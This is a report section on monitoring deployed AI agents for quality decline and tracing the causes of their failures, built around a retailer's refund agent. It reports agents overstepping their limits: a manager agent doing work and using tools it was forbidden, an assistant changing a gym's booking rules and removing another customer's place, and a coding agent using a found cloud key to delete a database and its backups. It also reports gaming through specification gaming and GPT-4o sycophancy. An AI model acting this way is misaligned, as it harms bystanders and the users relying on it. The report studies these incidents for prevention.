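Here $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ chooses for request $x$, such as paying, refusing or passing the case to a person. Suppose a new version of the refund agent pays 10 claims that the old one refused, and refuses 10 that the old one paid. In a set of 400 claims, the share paid stays the same, but $D$ is 5%, and an employee can read the 20 cases that changed. The agent's choices are partly random, so the retailer should first run the old version twice to see how large $D$ is without an update. A change from a $72 refund to a $90 one doesn't affect $D$, because both outcomes count as "pay". *RADE* therefore pairs $D$ with a check of correctness.

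Running both versions on the same cases also makes a drop in accuracy easier to detect. Suppose the old version gets 360 of 400 cases right and the new one gets 348 right, with 20 cases going from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven among those 28 cases would happen only about 4% of the time. If each version had been tested on a different set of 400 cases, the same scores would not be enough to rule out chance.

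The test set should check output formats as well as decisions. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) gave programming tasks to several Claude versions. One version wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its results in an extra layer of data, which could break software that reads them. One model's database function passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The paper suggests that the supplier had changed its infrastructure without announcing it, but a single failure could also be random.

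A fixed test set becomes less useful over time because the retailer's policy and products change and developers learn which cases the agent has to pass. Suppliers may also train new models on published test questions. *GRAFITE* (2026), which describes a system for testing models on reported issues, notes that a fixed set can give inflated scores, while a constantly updated one makes progress hard to measure. The retailer could hide half of its cases from developers and add some new ones every quarter, reporting scores on the new cases separately at first. If the score on the fixed set rises from 90% to 97% over a year while the score on new cases stays at 90%, the developers have probably tuned the agent to the fixed set.

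Companies can also use a fixed set of tests as a gate to block bad releases. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes 38 test runs on a language-model application over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases. The gate rejected the first two runs and passed the other 36. No approved version later failed the same gate, but approved versions could still have had faults that the gate doesn't measure.

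**A fresh sample** reflects current customers and data. Comparing it with the fixed set helps narrow down the cause of a decline. If only the fresh sample's score falls, the likely cause is a change in the mix of cases, customers' behaviour or live data. If both scores fall, the model, the instructions or the grader has probably changed. If only the fixed set's score falls, a policy change may have made its answer key out of date.

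**Running a new version silently** means giving it copies of live cases without letting it pay anyone. Employees only need to grade the cases where the old and new versions disagree. If they disagree on 5% of 2,000 cases, grading those 100 takes about eight hours. This won't reveal mistakes that both versions make. The software must give both versions the same data. If the old version refunds an order before the new one looks it up, the new version will correctly refuse a second refund, and this will count as a disagreement. The method doesn't work well for conversations, since a customer can't answer a question that only the silent version asked.

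**Releasing an update to a small share of customers** shows how people respond, but the results depend on what the company measures. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that led the model to flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. Evaluations before launch generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. It began a full rollback on April 28.

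When the retailer tests a new version this way, it should compare payments and correctness as well as customer satisfaction. It also needs enough cases to detect rare errors. If 1% of customers get the new version, it will handle about 470 cases a week. Even if it made seriously harmful refunds twice as common, at one in 1,000, there would be a 63% chance that none occurred in a given week.

### Detecting a small fall from weekly data

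The retailer doesn't have to wait for the end of the month. Suppose it grades 100 random runs a week and normally finds about 10 faulty ones, with a standard deviation of 3.

A control chart plots each week's count of faulty runs against a fixed limit, often three standard deviations from the average. Here the limit is 19. If quality stays at 90%, the count will exceed the limit about once in ten years. If quality falls to 87%, the count will exceed it in only 3% of weeks, so the chart will take 31 weeks on average to detect the drop.

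Cumulative-sum detection, or CUSUM, is faster because it adds up small excesses from week to week:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

Here $x_t$ is the number of faulty runs in week $t$. The reference value $k$ is 11.4, the count that is equally likely whether quality is 90% or 87%. In the following data, quality falls to about 87% after week 4, and the alarm triggers when $C$ exceeds 15.5.

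| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs | 9 | 12 | 8 | 11 | 14 | 12 | 15 | 11 | 16 | 13 | 12 | 14 |
| $C$ | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 11.0 | 12.6 | 13.2 | 15.8 |

CUSUM raises an alarm in week 12, eight weeks after quality fell. The control chart never raises one, because no week has more than 16 faulty runs. CUSUM with this limit takes about ten weeks on average to detect a fall of this size.

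The limit of 15.5 comes from a result in *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026). Multiplying $C$ by 0.296 turns it into a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better 87% fits the recent data than 90% does. If the alarm sounds when this ratio reaches $\eta$, the average time to a false alarm is at least $e^{\eta}$ weeks. A limit of 15.5 makes $\eta$ about 4.6, so the average is at least about 100 weeks, and probably several hundred.

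Those figures assume that the retailer knows its normal fault rate. If the true rate was 11% all along, false alarms would come about every year and a half. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that a fixed baseline may not suit agents that learn or whose users adapt to them. But a moving baseline can hide a gradual fall in quality, so the retailer should change its baseline only after finding out why quality changed.

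An ordinary significance test is a poor substitute if the retailer repeats it every week, because each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and those chances add up. *Who Drifted* (2026) compared ways of detecting changes in a model judge, with 60 repetitions on each of two datasets. An ordinary test, repeated after every new observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed on one dataset and 67% on the other. A test designed for repeated checking raised one in about 3%.

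That test uses an e-process, a running value that starts at 1 and doesn't tend to grow if nothing has changed. For the retailer, each faulty run could multiply the value by $0.13/0.10 = 1.3$, and each correct run by $0.87/0.90 \approx 0.967$. If 10% of runs are faulty, the average factor is exactly 1:

$$0.10 \times \frac{0.13}{0.10} + 0.90 \times \frac{0.87}{0.90} = 1$$

*CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models, explains that if the alarm sounds when the value reaches $1/\alpha$, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\alpha$, however often anyone checks. To keep that chance to at most 5%, the retailer would wait for the value to reach 20. With the data in the table, a test started in week 5 reaches 24 in week 9, while a test started in week 1 drops to 0.18 during the four good weeks and has reached only 18 by week 12. The retailer should therefore start a new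 test with each version of the agent, although every new test adds another chance of up to 5% of a false alarm.

### Keeping the graders steady

None of these methods can distinguish a worse agent from a stricter grader. The retailer should keep the judge's model, its instructions and the rubric unchanged for as long as possible. When one of them has to change, employees can have both versions grade the same old and new runs:

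| | Old judge passes | New judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| November runs | 86% | 90% |
| January runs | 83% | 87% |

If the retailer compared the old judge's score for November with the new judge's score for January, quality would seem to have risen from 86% to 87%. But each judge's scores fell by 3 points between those months. If one judge's scores had risen and the other's had fallen, people would have to grade a sample from both months.

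The retailer can regrade only while it has access to both the old judge and the full text of the old runs. It should therefore regrade before the supplier retires the judge model, and keep a few hundred runs, with personal data removed, beyond its usual storage period.

A company can detect unannounced changes in the judge by having it rescore a set of runs that people have already graded. The runs and the human grades stay the same, so if the judge's scores shift by more than their usual variation, the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* applied an e-process to such a set and detected 97% of judge changes on one dataset and 83% to 100% on the other, depending on the change. A conventional detector avoided false alarms but missed a small increase in the judge's leniency.

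Graders' standards can change too. The retailer can mix 20 previously graded runs into each month's reviews without marking them, then compare the new grades with the old ones. It should also store the refund policy in force at the time with each grade. If the retailer starts refunding delivery charges, a run that correctly left them out last year would now be wrong, even though neither the agent nor the grader has changed.

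### Anthropic's accounts of falling quality

Anthropic has published two unusually detailed accounts of quality problems in its services. *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers August and September 2025, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers March and April 2026.

| Cause | Start | Fix or reversal | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long texts | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 |
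| A configuration error put foreign characters or code errors into answers | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 |
| A compiler bug sometimes removed the most likely next token | August 25 or 26, 2025 | September 4 to 12, depending on the model | 9 to 18 |
| Claude Code reasoned less by default, to respond faster | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 |
| A bug kept deleting earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 |
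| A new instruction limited the length of the agent's text | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 |

Of the six errors, Anthropic gives a share of traffic only for the routing error. It affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first. A routine change on August 29 then sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had much worse service than others.

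A fault that affects 0.8% of requests barely changes the average score. Suppose a service normally gets 90% of requests right, and the fault makes every affected request fail. The score drops by 0.7 points, and the company would need to grade about 28,000 requests per period to detect the drop. If the fault affected 16% of requests, about 100 would be enough. The true effect was smaller because many of the affected requests probably still got good answers.

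Users started reporting problems with Claude in early August 2025, but Anthropic found the reports hard to distinguish from ordinary complaints and did not investigate until late August. Its evaluations were noisy and missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the incident resolved on September 17, six weeks after the first bug appeared.

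In 2026 the tests failed for other reasons. Before reducing the default level of reasoning, Anthropic measured a slight loss of quality and accepted it in return for speed, but users disagreed with that trade-off. The bug that deleted earlier reasoning appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and it got through code reviews, automated tests and use by staff. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week. The length limit passed several weeks of internal testing, but one evaluation in a broader set run later showed a 3% drop.

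Anthropic promised in 2025 to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. After the 2026 problems, it said more of its staff would use the same version as customers, and that it would release risky changes gradually, with a waiting period to check for problems.

Users' own records can help reveal a decline. InfoQ (2026) reports that a user, Stella Laurenzo, audited 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that the agent had shifted from reading code before changing it to editing straight away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in the audit, but the symptoms largely match. The retailer could make the same kind of check by counting how often its agent reads the policy before paying. Anthropic relied on user complaints, but the retailer can't rely on complaints to find overpayments.

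### Unannounced changes in rented models

How often do suppliers change a model without telling customers? Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 model services from 10 providers every hour over more than four months. They sent each service the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply, along with the logarithms of the probabilities the model had given to the likeliest tokens. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so Chauvin and colleagues compared averages from two successive 24-hour windows:

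$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\,\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $\bar{a}_i$ is the average log probability of token $i$ in each window, and $m$ is the number of different tokens. They reported a change only if $S$ was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, or 0.86 per service per year. All but three affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and which users might therefore expect to stay the same. They found no changes in 19 OpenAI services. When they asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't answer and two declined to give details, though one of the two that declined, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

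The method would cost about 14 cents a year for each service at GPT-4.1's prices. In tests on five small models, it could detect changes as small as a single step of extra training. But only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the necessary probabilities. The method also doesn't show whether the model has become better or worse, or whether only the hardware has changed. The retailer could rerun its fixed set whenever the method detects a change.

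Daily benchmarks measure quality directly, but with more noise. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) uses about 100 everyday tasks, such as identifying birds and counting folded clothes in photographs. A complete run costs about $50, and the questions are private so that suppliers can't train models on them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score dipped slightly between July 26 and 27, and on July 29 OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. The timing suggests that the change may have caused the dip, but scores also moved enough on other days to change the models' ranking. With so few tasks, some of those movements could be random.

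Some published figures on drift come from simulations rather than real agents. *Agent Drift* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of 847 workflows, detectable drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions. That figure depends on the simulation's design, so the retailer shouldn't use it to decide how often to test its agent.

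## How is the cause of a failure found and fixed?

Weekly scores can show that an agent is getting worse, but to repair it, an engineer has to find out what went wrong in particular runs. For example, the order system might start listing prices with the discount already applied, so the agent subtracts it again and refunds $54 for the $72 coat. At first, the retailer has only the customer's complaint.

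### From the complaint to a timeline

The engineer on call confirms the $54 payment in the ledger. Nobody knows the cause yet, but the coat was discounted, so the engineer blocks the agent from using `issue_refund` on discounted items and sends those claims to employees. If the retailer gets 5,000 of these claims a month, handling them takes employees about 14 hours a day in total. Stopping the agent completely would create far more work for them, so the narrow block is reasonable as long as someone checks that refunds on full-price items are still correct.

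Next, the engineer saves the trace, the exact instructions, the versions of the model and tools, and the order data as the agent received them. If somebody edits the instructions before they are saved, the team may not be able to reproduce the failure.

An employee then pays the missing $18 and links the payment to the original run. Having the agent process the claim again would be risky, because the payment service might accept a second refund of $72, bringing the total to $126.

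The engineer can now put the events in order, using several records:

| Time | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| May 2 | An engineer tells the agent to subtract discounts from listed prices | History of the instructions |
| June 1, 02:00 | The order system starts listing prices with the discount already taken off | Supplier's release notes |
| June 4, 10:14:02 | The agent receives "coat $72, discount $18" | Trace |
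| June 4, 10:14:05 | The agent requests a refund of $54 | Trace |
| June 4, 10:14:06 | The payment service approves it, since $54 is less than the price paid | Payment service's log |
| June 7 | The customer complains | Customer-service records |

Clocks on different computers can disagree by seconds, so the links between spans show the order of events within a run more reliably than the times do. The two most important events happened before the run began. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to maintain agents, also defines anomalies to include problems from before a run, such as unclear instructions.

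### Why the visible error is often not the cause

The visible error is the $54 in the payment call. If the engineer corrected only that number, the next refund would still be wrong. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives a similar example in which an agent reads a hidden instruction, decides to pay a refund and then calls the payment tool, which only carries out that decision.

The cause of a failure can lie in an earlier run. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents had to fix several bugs in a row. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when starting from correct code, but 36.5% when continuing from their own earlier work.

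Researchers often look for the decisive error, defined as the earliest step whose correction alone would have turned the failure into a success. Many failures have no such step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) examined 596 failed runs by airline and retail service agents. In only 66 of them did the agent take an action that made the correct result impossible, and in retail the share was about 2%. Most of the other agents stopped or handed the customer to a person before finishing. For failures like these, the engineer should look for what the agent left out. The agents studied were weak, succeeding in only 64 of 660 runs, so stronger ones may fail differently.

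The $54 refund has a different problem, because two separate changes would each have prevented it:

| | Listed price before discount | Listed price after discount |
|---|---|---|
| Agent subtracts the discount | $72 | $54 |
| Agent doesn't subtract it | $90 | $72 |

The failure occurs only when the instruction is used with the new data. The safest fix is to calculate refunds from the amount the customer was charged instead of the listed price.

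### Testing a cause by replay

Causal attribution by replay means restoring a run to a chosen step, changing one thing, letting the agent continue several times and comparing how often it fails. The effect of a change at step $k$ is

$$\Delta_k = F_0 - F_k$$

Here $F_0$ is the share of unchanged reruns that fail, and $F_k$ is the share that fail after the change. For the $54 refund, the results might look like this:

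| Change | Failures in 20 reruns |
|---|---|
| None | 19 |
| Order data in the old format | 1 |
| No instruction to subtract discounts | 1 |
| A more polite complaint from the customer | 19 |

The second and third rows confirm the two causes, and the last row rules out the customer's tone.

Some failures are due to chance. Suppose the data and instructions match, but the agent overlooks the discount in one run out of five and requests $90. Shah's method tests such a run by having the model make one of its decisions again, with nothing else changed, and then continue to the end:

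| Rerun starting from | Share that fail |
|---|---|
| Request for the order | 20% |
| Request for the policy | 20% |
| Request for the refund | 20% |
| Message to the customer | 100% |

The first two steps look as important as the third only because every rerun that starts at either of them also repeats the third. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a new decision still makes a clear difference, which here is the refund request. In the $54 case, almost every rerun fails no matter which step before the payment it starts from, so the engineer should look at the instructions and the data instead of blaming an unlucky choice by the model.

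When a failure needs two mistakes, measuring them one at a time counts some of the blame twice. Suppose a wrong payment happens only if the agent both misreads the order and skips the policy, and it makes each mistake in 30% of reruns. Let $v$ be the failure rate when the listed mistakes stay as they were and the agent decides everything else again. With both mistakes kept, $v$ is 1. With one kept, it is 0.3, and with neither, it is 0.09. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result among contributors, averages what a mistake adds with and without the other:

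$$\phi_1 = \frac{[v(1) - v(\varnothing)] + [v(1,2) - v(2)]}{2} = \frac{0.21 + 0.70}{2} = 0.455$$

The two shares add up to 0.91, which is the full difference between 1 and 0.09. In a simulation with this structure, Shah's program estimated the shares at 0.44 and 0.45, and the share of an irrelevant third step at about zero. Shah tested the method only on simulations with known answers, and the demonstrations used imitation tools.

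Twenty reruns are enough to distinguish a 95% failure rate from a 5% one, but not to detect small effects. If 4 of 20 reruns fail, the true failure rate could be from about 8% to 42%.

### When a replay misleads

By June 7, the order shows refunds of $54 and $18. An agent that reads the current record will correctly refuse to pay again, so a rerun won't reproduce the failure. The engineer can give the agent the saved tool results instead, but if the agent makes a tool call that wasn't in the original run, there will be no saved result for it. If the retailer has a test copy of the order system, restoring it to its June 4 state solves this problem. Reruns must never reach the live payment service.

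The model may have changed too. Shah points out that models run by outside suppliers can vary even with the randomness setting at zero. The engineer must therefore compare against new reruns with nothing changed, and should first check that these still fail about as often as the live agent did.

A saved copy of a run can be incomplete even if it reproduces all the visible data exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 points in simulated runs whose tools sometimes failed at random, then continued the runs from each point. The continuation differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when the tool failure rate was 5%, and in 20 of 24 when it was 20%. Continuations from the same saved point always matched one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the fault. The saved data lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when tools failed. Once they restored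 it, every continuation matched the original.

That experiment used no AI model, and the final results were the same in every run, so it doesn't show how often such differences lead to a wrong diagnosis. But it supports Pakhomov and Nijkamp's proposal that anyone who reports a cause found by replay should also report how closely unchanged replays match the original run.

They also warn against changing what the agent sees without making the same change in its environment. If the engineer deletes the $54 payment from the history but leaves it in the ledger, the agent faces a situation that could never have occurred.

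Some failures depend on conditions that a short replay doesn't recreate, such as the idle hour that triggered Claude Code's reasoning bug.

### Testing the fix and finding other customers

The retailer changes the payment service so that it calculates the refund from the amount charged, and the agent chooses only the items and the reason. The engineer reruns the failed case with both data formats, then reruns the whole fixed test set. Ordinary software now calculates the refund and gives the same answer every time, but the agent's choice of items still varies. If the agent chooses correctly in all 60 reruns of a case, its true failure rate for that case is probably below 5%.

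Between June 1 and June 7, the agent handled about 1,000 claims on discounted items. A program can compare each refund with the price paid and find the other customers who received too little. If the average shortfall is $18, the retailer owes them about $18,000. It should pay them without waiting for complaints. It should also check claims from the few weeks before June 1, in case the supplier introduced the change gradually.

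The retailer adds the coat to the fixed set in both data formats, but that wouldn't catch the supplier's next change. A better safeguard is to check that every order's listed prices minus its discounts equal the total the customer paid. For the coat and boots, the old format gives $90 + $60 − $18 = $132, which is correct, but the new one gives $72 + $60 − $18 = $114. This check would have raised an alarm at the first discounted order on June 1. After adding it, the retailer can let the agent handle discounted items again, starting with a small share of claims.

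### What the datasets of failed runs contain

Diagnosis by hand is slow, so researchers have tested whether AI models can do it. Three datasets from 2025 are common starting points. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, known as Who&When, labels the agent and step responsible for each failure. MAST classifies failures in systems with several agents. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) marked every error they found in each trace, including minor ones.

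| Dataset | Material | Labels | Early results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Failures from 127 multi-agent systems | One responsible agent and one decisive step per run | Correct step in 25.5% of runs in one part and 8.8% in the other |
| MAST | 150 traces to develop the classification; more than 1,600 in all | 14 kinds of failure | Design changes improved results by 9.4% and 15.6% |
| TRAIL | 148 traces of web research and software repair, with 1,987 spans | 841 errors, each with a place, type and severity | Gemini 2.5 Pro got place and type both right 11% of the time |

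Four people with experience in software and debugging labelled TRAIL. Labelling and checking a trace took almost two hours. Reviewers checked 63 traces and changed 5% to 6% of the spans. Deshpande and colleagues take this as high agreement, but it is weaker evidence than two independent sets of labels. A reviewer who sees an existing label may be inclined to accept it. About 42% of the errors were badly formatted output or failures to follow instructions. The researchers had added restrictions to the software-repair agent to provoke errors, so a retailer shouldn't expect the same mix of errors.

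A MAST label describes a problem in a run, but that problem may not have caused the failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to newer models. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification (an agent approving a wrong result) appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 94% of failed runs and 50% of successful ones.

The table's early results come from older models, and scores in newer tests are higher. *Who&When Pro*, a larger successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failed runs. Its developers replayed the start of a successful run exactly and then inserted one error, so they know where the failure began. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested three models on 311 of these runs, and each found the faulty step in 56% to 59% of them.

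Xu and Gao also showed that such scores can be misleading. A simple word-based program found the error in all 311 runs because the inserted errors had recognizable wording, even though it couldn't compare one step with another. Models trained on the labels also scored nearly 100%, apparently because the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the error. When Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps, these models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while the scores of two untrained models fell by at most 9.

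Failures that agents cause by themselves are a better test. On 55 such failures from another dataset (AFTraj), GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each found the first faulty turn 54.5% of the time, compared with 20% for a word-based program. Xu and Gao didn't test the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

A method can also score well by always naming the last step as the cause. Naagarajan and Streif found that this rule was right in 67% to 96% of the cases they examined, because so many of the labelled causes were at the end of the run. The rule did little better than chance on failures whose decisive step they could confirm by replay. A supplier that advertises 80% accuracy should therefore state how accurate the last-step rule is on the same data.

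Some newer methods use evidence beyond the transcript. *SIRCA* (2026) starts from a user's complaint and traces the error backwards without rerunning the agent. It improved accuracy on the two parts of Who&When by 37% and 14% relative to the best earlier method. A 37% relative gain would raise an accuracy of 20% to about 27%. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes AutoTriage, a model judge that can run code and tests while it investigates. On software tasks, its agreement with people reached a kappa of 0.83, compared with 0.93 between people. AutoTriage sorts failures by type of cause, including faults in the task itself, which is easier than identifying the exact step at fault.

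For the retailer, a model can usefully suggest two or three possible causes, which an engineer then tests by replay.

### Finding repeated failures across many runs

Several hundred failures may come from only a few causes. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of how agents coordinate, grouped descriptions of failures into 16 themes. In one theme (109 descriptions), agents moved without confirming a puzzle's layout, and in another (64 descriptions), they stated wrong counts without checking them. The retailer could have a model describe each failed run in one sentence, then group similar sentences and ask an employee to read ten traces from each group.

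The largest group isn't necessarily the most important cause. If 40% of failed runs skipped the policy lookup, the retailer needs to know what share of successful runs skipped it too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp give an example from a security benchmark, where 84.9% of successful attacks arrived through responses from outside services. But 84.6% of the labelled tasks used that route, so the first figure alone doesn't show that the route is a serious weakness.

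Process mining turns a log of events into a map of which steps follow which, and how often. Businesses already use it to study how orders and invoices move through departments. For agents, it can combine hundreds of traces into one map. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) does this with OpenTelemetry traces, counting model calls that share the same standing instructions as one kind of step.

Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, gave three agents the same sum, $1 + 2 - 3 \times 4/5$, 290 times. One agent split up expressions, one calculated, and a manager was supposed to delegate the work. The map showed that the manager did some of the arithmetic itself in most runs, although its instructions forbade this. It also showed that in rare runs the calculating agent used a tool for parentheses, because the model had added parentheses that weren't in the sum.

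The researchers first gave the manager an explicitly empty list of tools, but it still used some. They then made its instructions and the task description stricter, and the new map showed only the calculator using tools. For a payment tool, the retailer should also have the service refuse calls from the manager's account.

Fournier and colleagues also calculated how many runs such a map needs. At one branch, they had 122 runs, which gave a margin of error of 5.7 percentage points, and they needed 157 for a margin of 5. They would need 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a path that occurs in 1% of runs. The paper infers the dependencies in the map it calls "causal" from the times of tool calls, so replay is still necessary to show that changing one step would change the result.

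Maps make skipped steps easy to find. In *Agent Behavior Mining* (2026), which studied agents that handle coffee orders, one agent didn't calculate the total. Another estimated the preparation time before making the drink in 13 cases but skipped the estimate in 4 similar ones. But refunds of $54 and $72 go through the same steps, so the retailer's map would look normal unless it included the amounts.

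### Three incidents without an attacker

In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. The next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) discussed the case as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated goal in a way the user didn't intend.

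ASD's notice establishes what changed and that the user hadn't explicitly approved it. It doesn't include the agent's trace or the booking system's log, so readers can't tell whether the agent used a hidden flaw or an ordinary function that lacked a check. They also can't tell whether the gym has repaired the system. The public response was advice for users to approve and monitor an agent's actions, for online services to expect agents to find weaknesses quickly, and for developers to check who is making a request. The most direct repair would be for the booking system to enforce its own time limit and stop one customer from changing another's place.

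*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a coding agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds and then generated an apology. The agent was Cursor, which Mallett wrongly describes as operated by Anthropic. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) identifies the company as PocketOS and reports that the agent also deleted the backups. According to Smith, the agent had found an Amazon cloud key in the code it was reading and used it to reach the database.

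Both accounts are second-hand, so the details about the key are uncertain. The apology doesn't resolve this, because a model's explanation of its own action is weak evidence of what caused it. The cloud service's log would be better evidence, since it could show which key the agent used to delete the data and what else that key gave access to. Whatever happened, a company can reduce this risk by keeping keys out of its code and storing backups under an account that the agent's keys can't access.

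OpenAI's account of its September 20 incident, in which an agent in training reached an outside chatbot, is first-hand and more informative. The timeline suggests two faults: network settings that let the agent reach the chatbot, and a slow shutdown. Few companies publish enough detail for outsiders to separate causes in this way.

Nobody knows how common such incidents are. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, which sells data security products, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but a count of known cases doesn't give a rate.

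### Who answers for the failure

The customer who received $54 dealt only with the retailer, so the retailer should pay the missing $18 at once and settle any dispute with its suppliers later. Who bears the cost in the end depends on the contracts and the law that applies.

Replay showed that either the old data format or a different instruction would have prevented the error, but it can't show who had a duty to prevent it. The retailer bears most of the responsibility, because the supplier that changed the format announced the change in its release notes and the retailer didn't test its agent against it. That supplier would bear much more responsibility if it had changed the meaning of "price" without notice. The model's supplier bears little, because the model followed its instructions.

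More parties share responsibility in the gym case. The user let an agent act without approving each change. The agent's builder could have required confirmation before any action that affected someone else, and the booking service could have blocked the change. ASD gives separate advice to users, online services and developers, but doesn't assign legal blame. The customer who lost a place on the waiting list had no connection with the agent or its user, so the gym was in the best position to restore it.

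Failures between companies are also harder to investigate. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that belong to different owners and hold private information, and finds that some have no counterpart in MAST. In one of these, an agent never discovers what another agent can do. Each owner's log may then look normal, and neither owner can replay the whole exchange alone.

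A retailer should therefore arrange access to evidence before a failure occurs. Its contracts can require suppliers to announce changes in what their data means, keep old model versions available for a stated period, save logs when asked and share the relevant parts within a few days. The retailer should make the same promises to its own business customers, whose agents may soon be sending it refund claims.
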